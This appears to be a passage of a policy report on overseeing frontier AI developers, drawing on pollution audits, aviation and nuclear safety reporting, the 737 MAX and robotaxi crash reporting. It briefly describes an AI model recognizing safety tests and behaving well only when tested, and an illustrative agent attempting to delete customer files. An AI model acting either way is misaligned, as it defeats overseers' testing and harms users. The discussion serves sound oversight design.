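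The students also followed the theory only loosely. With a fine of $2.35, silence was cheaper on average, but 38 of them still reported. With a fine of $0.97 and free information, reporting was cheaper, but 63 stayed silent. Murphy and Stranlund suspect that differing attitudes to risk explain this, but they couldn't confirm it. A regulator that sets its penalty exactly at the theoretical threshold should therefore expect only some companies to come forward.

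The finding about search costs probably applies to AI developers, and the experiment may well understate the effect. A student who paid 20 cents always got the right answer, whereas a developer can spend months on tests and still miss a flaw. A 60% chance of inspection is also high for any regulator. The students also had to decide whether to report an accident before they knew if they had had one. A developer decides after seeing how bad the problem is, when the temptation to stay quiet is probably greater.

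Evidence from real companies suggests that they may report mainly their minor violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared these violations with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement, and found that the self-reported ones were typically minor. Companies may have had few serious violations to report, or they may have chosen not to report them. Murphy and Stranlund cite more favorable evidence from Stafford, who found that federal and state policies of this kind improved compliance at hazardous waste facilities. An AI regulator could make a similar comparison by checking whether the problems developers report are as serious as those government testers find.

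### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A regulator that doubts what companies report can require an outside audit. The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996, when its high court ordered them. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and eventually nobody trusted the results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were apparently skipping measurements. The state's pollution board gave the reports only a cursory review, and industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board didn't follow up on them.

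Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to try a different system. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants, of which 233, chosen at random, entered the new system and 240 stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever they found.
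3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, on unannounced visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated measurements at plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

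About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few plants in the old system had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

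The dirtiest plants reacted most because of how the board enforced the pollution limit. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for pollution just over the limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. So it was mainly the worst polluters who had reason to fear an honest audit. The same audits might have changed nothing under a regulator that never punished anyone.

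This trial is unusual in covering all three tests of learning, since the regulator got better information, the plants changed what they did, and pollution fell. The board seems to have learned too, as the trial's funder says on its page for *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* that the board was changing its audit rules in response to the results.

The trial can't show which part of the new system produced the results, because every plant under that system got all the parts at once. With 473 plants, the trial was too small to test each part separately. The parts probably also depend on each other. Under a flat fee, a plant could still shop around for a lenient auditor if auditors weren't randomly assigned, and a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe or skip the visit if nobody repeated the measurements. A government that copied only the central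 fund, for example, couldn't count on getting the same results. The accuracy bonus started only in the second year, and reported pollution jumped at that point by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing trend. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but it is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, since something else could have changed at the same time.

Leading US developers have pledged to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. If the developers choose and pay these auditors, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old ones. A common fund with fixed fees would be fairly easy to copy. Random assignment would be harder, because there are few frontier developers and an auditor may need months to learn how one of them works. Where auditors need time to learn how a firm works, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for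 longer than a year. They also argue that recent American experience suggests that, without oversight, concern for their reputations isn't enough to keep auditors honest in a concentrated market.

A more basic problem is that repeat measurements may be a weaker check on AI tests than on pollution audits. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney about ten days after the auditor and measure the same pollutant in the same way. The smoke doesn't react to being measured, although plants could cheat by running their cleaning equipment on the day of a scheduled audit, which is one reason for unannounced visits. An AI model may behave differently in a test than in use. If it recognizes a safety test, a second auditor who repeats that test may get the same misleading result, and the two auditors' agreement would create false confidence.

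Repeating a sample of tests would still expose auditors who invented results or never ran the tests, which was much of the problem in Gujarat. To catch a model that behaves well only when tested, the second auditor would need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaved with real users. Developers hold those records, and users' privacy limits who else can see them.

### Where inspectors look

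Gujarat's board also sent its own inspectors to plants, and the same researchers tested whether more visits would help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), they doubled the rate of inspections at a group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The board reserved its harsh penalties for extreme violators, and the random visits found fewer of these than the visits inspectors chose themselves.

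When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they suspected of polluting heavily. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those that the board expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits chosen this way reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This estimate comes from a simulation, because no group of plants in the trial received extra visits chosen by the inspectors. In the simulation, targeting helped even though the inspectors had what the researchers judged to be poor information about pollution. The researchers also concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

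For AI, this suggests that a larger inspection budget may achieve little if the regulator doesn't know what to inspect. A regulator could visit every frontier developer, since there are few, but it would still have to choose which models, safeguards and internal uses to examine closely. Gujarat's inspectors could learn from years of dealing with the same plants, but AI models change within months, so an inspector's knowledge goes out of date much faster unless new incident reports and test results update it.

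The Gujarat result also shows a drawback of limiting officials' discretion to guard against capture. Replacing inspectors' judgment with a lottery would have lost much of the benefit of their visits. A regulator could instead make a small share of its inspections random. These would find fewer violations, but they would reveal what inspectors tend to miss, and companies that aren't under suspicion would still face some chance of a visit.

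### Near misses that look like successes

Accurate information can still lead people to the wrong conclusion. Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, pieces of foam had regularly struck shuttles during launch. The shuttles came back, and NASA's engineers and managers seem to have worried less about the foam after each successful mission. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley use this example in *Management Insights* (2008) to introduce their experiments on near misses.

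In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants, who included students and NASA employees and contractors, rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and their ratings of the manager who failed differed from both. Participants judged the manager by the outcome, even though luck had separated the near miss from the failure.

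In a second set of studies, participants who had information about near misses chose a riskier option more often than those who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggests that these participants felt safer and took the risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Lowering that estimate could have been sensible, because a run of escapes is some evidence that a hazard is mild. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a fault destroys one mission in ten or one in a hundred. After ten safe missions with the fault present, the engineer should put the chance of the worse case at about 28% instead of 50%.

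How people interpret a near miss also affects the risks they take afterwards. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and made riskier decisions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracts this effect. NASA's records suggest that managers can influence the interpretation. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, researchers studied anomalies on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010 and found that the agency recognized near misses more often when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The study was observational, so something else, such as a recent accident, could have influenced both the leaders and their staff.

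A regulator that collects near misses without analyzing their causes could therefore make safety worse. Suppose developers report 40 cases in which an AI agent tried to delete a customer's files but the customer lost nothing. A permission system blocked 10 of the attempts, and the other 30 failed only because the server happened to be offline. Officials who see only the total might conclude that the safeguards work, when 30 of the cases are evidence of a dangerous fault. If the regulator then sends that total to every developer, developers may become less careful.

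A useful near-miss report would state what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again. The second question may be easier to answer for AI than for spaceflight. NASA couldn't launch the same shuttle a thousand times to see how often the foam did serious damage. A developer that has saved the model and a copy of its surroundings can run the same task repeatedly and count how often the agent causes harm, provided the model behaves the same way in the copy. Repeated testing is also more necessary for AI, because a widely used agent may repeat a task far more often than any shuttle flew. A fault that causes harm once in 1,000 attempts would probably look harmless after ten, but it would cause harm about 100 times in 100,000.

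It is unknown how strongly AI engineers share this bias. The NASA staff had professional experience of risk and still made the same mistake as students, so there is little reason to expect expertise alone to protect developers or regulators. But the participants judged short scenarios, while a real safety team can question the people involved and argue about the cause before deciding what to do.

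## Safety records from aviation and nuclear power

American aviation has collected reports of near misses from its own staff for half a century. Its main reporting system began after one airline's warning failed to reach another. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew descending towards Dulles airport near Washington narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no way to share the information with other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made a similar descent and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

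### How a pilot's report becomes a warning

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and also runs air traffic control, started a program for reporting safety lapses in May 1975. Pilots who used it were admitting their lapses to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took over the reports in April 1976. It studies aviation but can't punish anyone who works in it, and the pilots' association AOPA calls it a buffer between those who report lapses and those who police them. The FAA still funds the system and grants immunity to people who report.

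According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, dispatcher, flight attendant, mechanic or drone operator sends NASA an account of something unsafe. The sender's name and address go on a separate strip at the top.
2. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read the report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they send out a warning without the reporter's name.
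3. The analysts group reports of the same event and may phone a reporter to clarify something.
4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and removes all identifying details.
5. The most useful reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The FAA can't use a safety report sent to NASA to punish anyone unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

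When the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was accidental and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have filed a report within ten days of the violation or of the date when they should have noticed it.

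Because of the ten-day limit, pilots often have to decide whether to report before they know whether the FAA has noticed anything. In the reporting model, R is little more than the time it takes to fill in a form, and the waiver is worth having whenever the FAA might catch the pilot anyway. This probably helps explain why NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 8,800 a month, compared with about 400 a month in the system's early days. It also makes the number of reports a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, since many pilots may file mainly to protect their licenses.

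Between 1976 and 2023, NASA sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The alerts go to whoever could fix the problem, but NASA can't order anyone to act. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and promised to correct them. NASA chose these examples as successes, so they don't show how often alerts lead to fixes. Pilots also receive lessons directly through a monthly newsletter. AOPA traces the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight, to ASRS reports.

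### Reporting inside airlines

Removing names protects reporters but makes problems at a particular airline harder to fix. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which began in 1997, keeps identifying information. Mills describes it as a partnership between the FAA, an airline and its employees' union, under a written agreement. Two other programs collect information that employees may not have or may not volunteer.

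| Program | What it collects | Who receives it | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Accounts by individuals | NASA | No fine or suspension for most accidental violations |
| ASAP | Accounts by employees | The airline, the union and the FAA | No punishment of the employee based on the report |
| Flight-data monitoring | Recordings of routine flights | The airline, which can share the data with the FAA | Limits on the use of the data for enforcement |
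| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | Violations that an airline finds in its own operations | The FAA | Reduced penalties |

Flight-data monitoring also makes it easier to look for problems. Once the recorders and software are in place, an airline can check every flight for steep descents or hard landings, whether or not the crew noticed anything wrong. A developer that logs what its AI agents do could search those logs in a similar way, subject to users' privacy.

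These programs have led to practical fixes. In 2017, an airline crew landed on a taxiway instead of a runway and reported it through ASAP. According to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the crew explained that they could see only the taxiway lights because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. NBAA (2019) describes another case, in which a pilot confused two navigation points about 50 miles apart, KLINE and KLYNE, and the FAA renamed one of them. AeroSafety World (2012) reports that a similar program for air traffic controllers had led to corrections in 150 cases, including clearing condensation from control tower windows.

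The FAA also learned things that nobody had set out to report. In *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms*, Mills and Reiss (2014) studied ASAP and the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program and found that disclosures taught officials about the industry's usual practices, who does which job, what typically goes wrong and how companies deal with it. Airline managers learned about their own operations too. This "secondary learning", as Mills and Reiss call it, could be especially useful to an AI regulator, whose staff may never have seen how a developer decides that a model is ready for release. However, their evidence comes from two case studies of knowledge transfer and doesn't measure whether flying became safer.

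Such close contact can also make a regulator too trusting. *The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries* (Mills and Reiss, 2017) describes a case at Southwest Airlines, which disclosed in March 2007 that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep flying the aircraft for more than a week, although the disclosure program required the airline to stop the violation at once. Two FAA inspectors eventually took the case to Congress, and Southwest paid a $7.5 million penalty. Mills, quoted in Federal News Network's *Lessons learned from collaboration at FAA*, argues that disclosure programs should complement inspections and that companies have no incentive to disclose unless they might otherwise be fined.

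### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Someone still has to decide which hazards to fix first. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years, and in 1997 government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue it. A government official and an industry representative co-chaired the team. Its members included aircraft manufacturers, airlines, unions and the FAA, and each sent someone senior enough to commit the organization to action.

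CAST began with the most common causes of death. For crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, a team of analysts studied ten accident reports, reconstructed each sequence of events and proposed 106 remedies, scored for effectiveness. Another team judged whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, quick enough and acceptable to the public, among other criteria. This work led to eight safety projects, which members adopted voluntarily, and a permanent group of analysts tracked the results. Nobody could share another member's sensitive data without permission.

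Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in this work, wrote in AeroSafety World (2007) that the risk of fatal accidents had declined by 73%. That figure is an estimate by CAST's analysts, not a count of crashes. They weighted past accidents by severity, estimated how much each safety project would reduce the risk of each accident, and added up the results, so the total depends on their own judgment of how well the projects worked.

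The more famous figure is an 83% fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008. The FAA attributes it to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", but people often omit this qualification when they cite the figure. *Safer Skies*, from the pilots' union ALPA, also considers the joint teams as only one of several possible explanations. Every large airline operated in the same system, so there is no comparison group without CAST.

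The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) was formed in response to an unusually bad run of crashes, so the following decade would probably have looked better even if it had done nothing. Airline crashes are also so rare that a few of them can change the trend. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents over 23 years, with a total risk equal to 13.9 full planeloads of people killed, or about 0.6 a year. A single crash that kills everyone aboard therefore exceeds the yearly average.

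The evidence for individual fixes is better. Terrain alarms warn pilots who are flying too close to the ground, but they sometimes went off when the aircraft was safe, and pilots were starting to distrust them. The FAA and the airlines pool safety data from operators that account for 99% of US airline operations. Analysts used this data to find what triggered the false alarms, CAST adopted two remedies for them, and pilots reported fewer false alarms afterwards.

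### What airlines do with near misses

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether airlines learn from near misses. It compared each airline with itself over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between airlines. Airlines improved their safety after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warnings of serious danger.

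An airline that has just crashed might do better the next year simply because its luck returns to normal, but that explains less well why airlines also improve after other airlines' accidents. The finding also fits Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, in which people treated near misses as successes. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives the example of a Southwest jet that ran off the end of a short runway in Burbank, California, in 2000 after a steep, fast approach. Pilots had landed that way before without trouble, which made it seem normal.

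More recently, many warnings failed to prevent a disaster. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), which presented the National Transportation Safety Board's analysis to Congress, states that pilots had filed 85 ASAP reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. Position data showed many more, with airplanes and helicopters coming close to each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024 (Michigan Public, 2025).

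The FAA had much of this information. One of its automated systems produced 874 reports of potentially risky encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them mainly for rule violations and classified none as a near collision. After a near miss in 2013, controllers at the airport proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, and repeated the proposal in later years. They also asked for danger spots to appear on pilots' charts. The FAA refused, partly because it used the term "hotspot" only for hazards on the ground.

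Most helicopter operators didn't know how often they were involved in these incidents. Many of their aircraft lacked the equipment that warned the airline pilots, and nobody routinely told the operators about the alerts their aircraft set off. One operator that found out changed its procedures. The Army did not take part in the shared data system, and its pilots in the area had filed no reports of near collisions.

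The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to act on data and recommendations among the probable causes, and poor data sharing only as a contributing factor. The FAA ran the control tower and had designed the helicopter route, so the warnings were criticisms of its own work. Some staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist wouldn't speak to investigators until she had retired. The FAA removed the dangerous part of the route six weeks after the crash.

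### Factories that report themselves

Airlines and pilots have an unusually strong personal interest in avoiding crashes. Polluters pass much of the harm to others, which makes them a tougher test of self-reporting. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) studied US companies that voluntarily disclosed environmental violations and committed to policing themselves. These companies later complied better with the law and improved their environmental performance, which suggests that regulators acted reasonably in moving inspections away from them in the meantime.

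The companies weren't chosen at random, so reporting may be a sign of improvement rather than its cause. For example, a factory that has just hired a competent safety manager may both report more violations and pollute less. Regulators could still use these reports to decide where to send inspectors, but the study gives much less support to the hope that a reporting program will itself make companies safer. In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found the improvement only among plants with clean past records, so a company with a bad record shouldn't earn much trust by reporting a single violation.

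Once companies know that disclosure brings fewer inspections, they may also disclose trivial matters to keep inspectors away. More than 90% of the violations that companies disclosed under the US Environmental Protection Agency's policy concerned reporting and recordkeeping. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* suggests that some of these disclosures might have been meant as distractions, but could not show it.

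How much protection a law gives also matters. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across US states between 1989 and 2003, as states adopted different laws to encourage companies to audit themselves. Keeping audits confidential and granting limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, but broader immunity increased it, apparently because companies had less reason to prevent pollution. Arlen and Kraakman's theory predicts this result, which is a reason to keep some penalty in any safe harbor for AI developers.

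### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Executives across the industry realized that an accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others, and by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared danger.

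About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including staff on loan from other nuclear companies. The inspectors spend around two weeks watching people work and then rate the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives have learned at private meetings how their plants compare. Rees thought embarrassment in front of their peers was one of the institute's most effective tools.

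A poor rating can also cost a plant money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO ratings when it sets premiums. The insurer also requires plants to belong to INPO. Federal law makes the owners of all large reactors share the cost of a severe accident at any one of them, once the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors.

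The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a plant or close it, but INPO can't. The NRC sees INPO's findings and generally keeps them confidential. When a public interest group sued for INPO reports, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally release them to the public. The secrecy helps inspectors get frank answers, but it prevents people who live near a plant from finding out its rating. It also rules out the kind of public interest watchdog that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

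The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depends on the NRC. INPO criticized the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987, the NRC learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the reactors to shut down. INPO's president then blamed management in a letter to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's persuasion worked partly because companies knew the NRC could step in.

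US nuclear plants became more reliable. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably helped, since it tracked these shutdowns and pressed plants that had many of them to improve. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same period, and operators gained experience. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with.

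Both bodies can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. NRC staff had wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced that decision.

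In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended that offshore drilling companies set up a safety institute like the nuclear power industry's. The commission expected this to be harder for oil companies, because they compete with each other and guard their technology. It also wanted the institute to supplement a stronger government regulator, not replace one.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

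While pilots were reporting their mistakes to NASA, the FAA was failing to learn about a much more dangerous problem at Boeing. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it was selecting and managing these employees itself. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, according to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft.

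The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The version Boeing first described to the FAA worked only in unusual high-speed maneuvers. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far. The software relied on a single sensor, so one faulty reading could set it off repeatedly.

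Key FAA officials didn't know about the change. A Boeing pilot had asked the FAA's training specialists to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed, knowing only about the milder version. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training requirements low, because its contract with Southwest promised a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. This resembles the hidden gain in Laffont and Tirole's model, because Boeing saved money as long as the regulator believed the new aircraft flew much like the old one. Boeing didn't need to bribe anyone, since the officials didn't have the information.

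In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people aboard. The FAA had lacked vital information before the crash, but now it knew about the danger. It sent airlines an emergency order on how pilots should respond, and in December its own written analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA judged that there was time for a repair and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for similar reasons, killing 157 people.

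The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed the plane's MCAS flight-control software to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event, and the FAA required pilots to train in simulators. A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and changes to them. It also gives the FAA a say in which of their employees act on its behalf and penalizes managers who pressure those employees. In January 2021, Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA.

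These reforms dealt mainly with design. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The FAA then sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and limited how many 737 MAXs the company could build each month.

Aviation's voluntary reporting programs were running while Boeing developed the 737 MAX, but they mostly collect reports of events from pilots, controllers and airlines. A few people at Boeing knew how MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the plane, had changed, and reporting it could have delayed a valuable product. Information about an unreleased frontier model is much more like what those employees knew than like a pilot's report of a missed turn.

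### How far frontier AI resembles these industries

Reporting works well in aviation partly because crews fly similar aircraft to the same airports every day, so they can learn from each other's mistakes. AI is better suited to reporting in one respect, because every copy of a model has the same flaws and a developer can often fix every copy at once. Lessons are harder to transfer between developers, whose models differ and change with each release. Reports about working practices, such as a test environment that wasn't properly isolated, should stay useful for longer than reports about one model's quirks.

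In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report safety problems, including near misses, to government. They want the recipient to be able to keep secrets, understand the technology, act on what it learns and remain independent. Aviation divided these qualities between two agencies. NASA is trusted to receive the reports, and the FAA has the power to act. CAISSI, the US evaluator formerly called CAISI, could play NASA's part because it can't punish anyone. However, no US agency licenses frontier models, so none can promise to leave developers' licenses alone, as the FAA does for pilots. ASRS also protects individuals, and an AI version could take reports from engineers whose employers would prefer to stay silent.

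Frontier developers have less reason than nuclear companies to worry about each other's safety. American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they gained little from another utility's accident. An AI developer's accident could bring stricter rules for the whole industry, but it could also send customers to its competitors. Unlike nuclear companies, developers don't share the cost of each other's accidents through a common insurance scheme. The Frontier Model Forum has an agreement to share information, but it doesn't inspect or rate its members as INPO does.

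Kolt and colleagues would share the scheme's safety information only with developers that contribute, giving them another reason to take part. This would discourage free riding, but it would leave out the developers that may need the warnings most. In aviation, for example, the Army was outside the shared data system, though its helicopters were among those flying close to airliners near Washington.

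A regulator also needs the power to act and the willingness to use it. The FAA could have closed the helicopter route and grounded the 737 MAX earlier, but it did so only after people had died. The European Commission is closer to the FAA's position because it has legal powers, which the British and American government evaluators lack. A developer that disagrees with the evaluators' warnings can ignore them, much as Peach Bottom's owner ignored INPO until the NRC shut the plant.

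## How car and medical regulators have worked with AI developers

Car and medical regulators have years of experience with AI products and, unlike government evaluators, legal powers over the companies that make them. A robotaxi drives and a diagnostic program reads scans, so it is usually clear when one has failed, which should make learning from failures easier than with frontier models.

### Crash reports for automated cars

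In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Before that, the agency had few timely sources of information about such crashes, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order covers Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems. Level 2 driver assistance can steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver has to pay attention throughout. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions.

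The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Five days |
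| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

A crash counts if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds beforehand until the crash ended. The deadline runs from when the company hears about the crash, even if it hears from a news story and hasn't checked the facts. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

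Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update within ten days. They complained that the one-day deadline meant keeping staff on call at weekends. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency agreed to five days because its own staff often didn't follow up on a report for several days, and most companies contacted it directly about notable crashes anyway. The companies benefited from the change, but NHTSA could check their main argument against its own records, so this looks more like persuasion than regulatory capture.

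In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). This fits the agency's account, but the same-day notice was voluntary, and a company with something to hide could wait until the deadline.

A bigger weakness is that companies need only report crashes they know about. In its comments to the agency, Consumer Reports (2026) described two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed the data collection to detect crashes. It learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later from federal investigators. The theory of disclosure predicts this problem, in which a company doesn't look for what it would have to report. Consumer Reports proposed requiring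 any manufacturer that can monitor its vehicles to identify crashes.

In 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the reporting program for three years and received 14 comments. It said most of the suggested changes went beyond what it intended for a renewal, so it left the order unchanged. The gap that Ford's case exposed therefore remains.

### Why crash counts are hard to compare

NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on driver assistance and 5,400 on automated driving. It publishes most of the details, but crash counts are a poor basis for ranking companies because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. For example, if one company has 50 crashes over 10 million miles and another has 20 over 1 million, the second has fewer crashes but four times as many per mile.

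Even a crash rate per mile could mislead if one company's cars drive mostly on quiet suburban roads and the other's drive mostly in city centers. A robotaxi operator also owns its cars and receives detailed data from their sensors. A manufacturer of privately owned cars may learn of a crash only if the customer calls, so it may report fewer crashes.

Comparisons over time have problems too. The 2025 amendment removed some minor crashes from the monthly reports by setting the $1,000 threshold, so a fall in reports after June 2025 doesn't necessarily mean that crashes fell. It also ended reporting of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was a tow-away, a change that Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticized. Outsiders can try to correct for some of this by reading each crash's description, but companies may ask NHTSA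 to keep it confidential.

The reports are more useful as leads. An investigator can learn what to ask a company about from a handful of similar crashes, even if nobody can calculate how common such crashes are. This only works if the company describes the crashes honestly.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

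Cruise met regulators the next day, and later hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate what it had told them. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that afternoon's meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Cruise's staff had planned to play a video of the crash and let officials see for themselves what had happened. Poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing all of the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out.

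The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency that dealt with Cruise, rather than from Cruise itself. It asked Cruise for the full footage, received it on October 13 and suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the whole video at their first meeting.

| Body | Date | Action against Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended its driverless permits |
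| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | Penalty of $112,500 |
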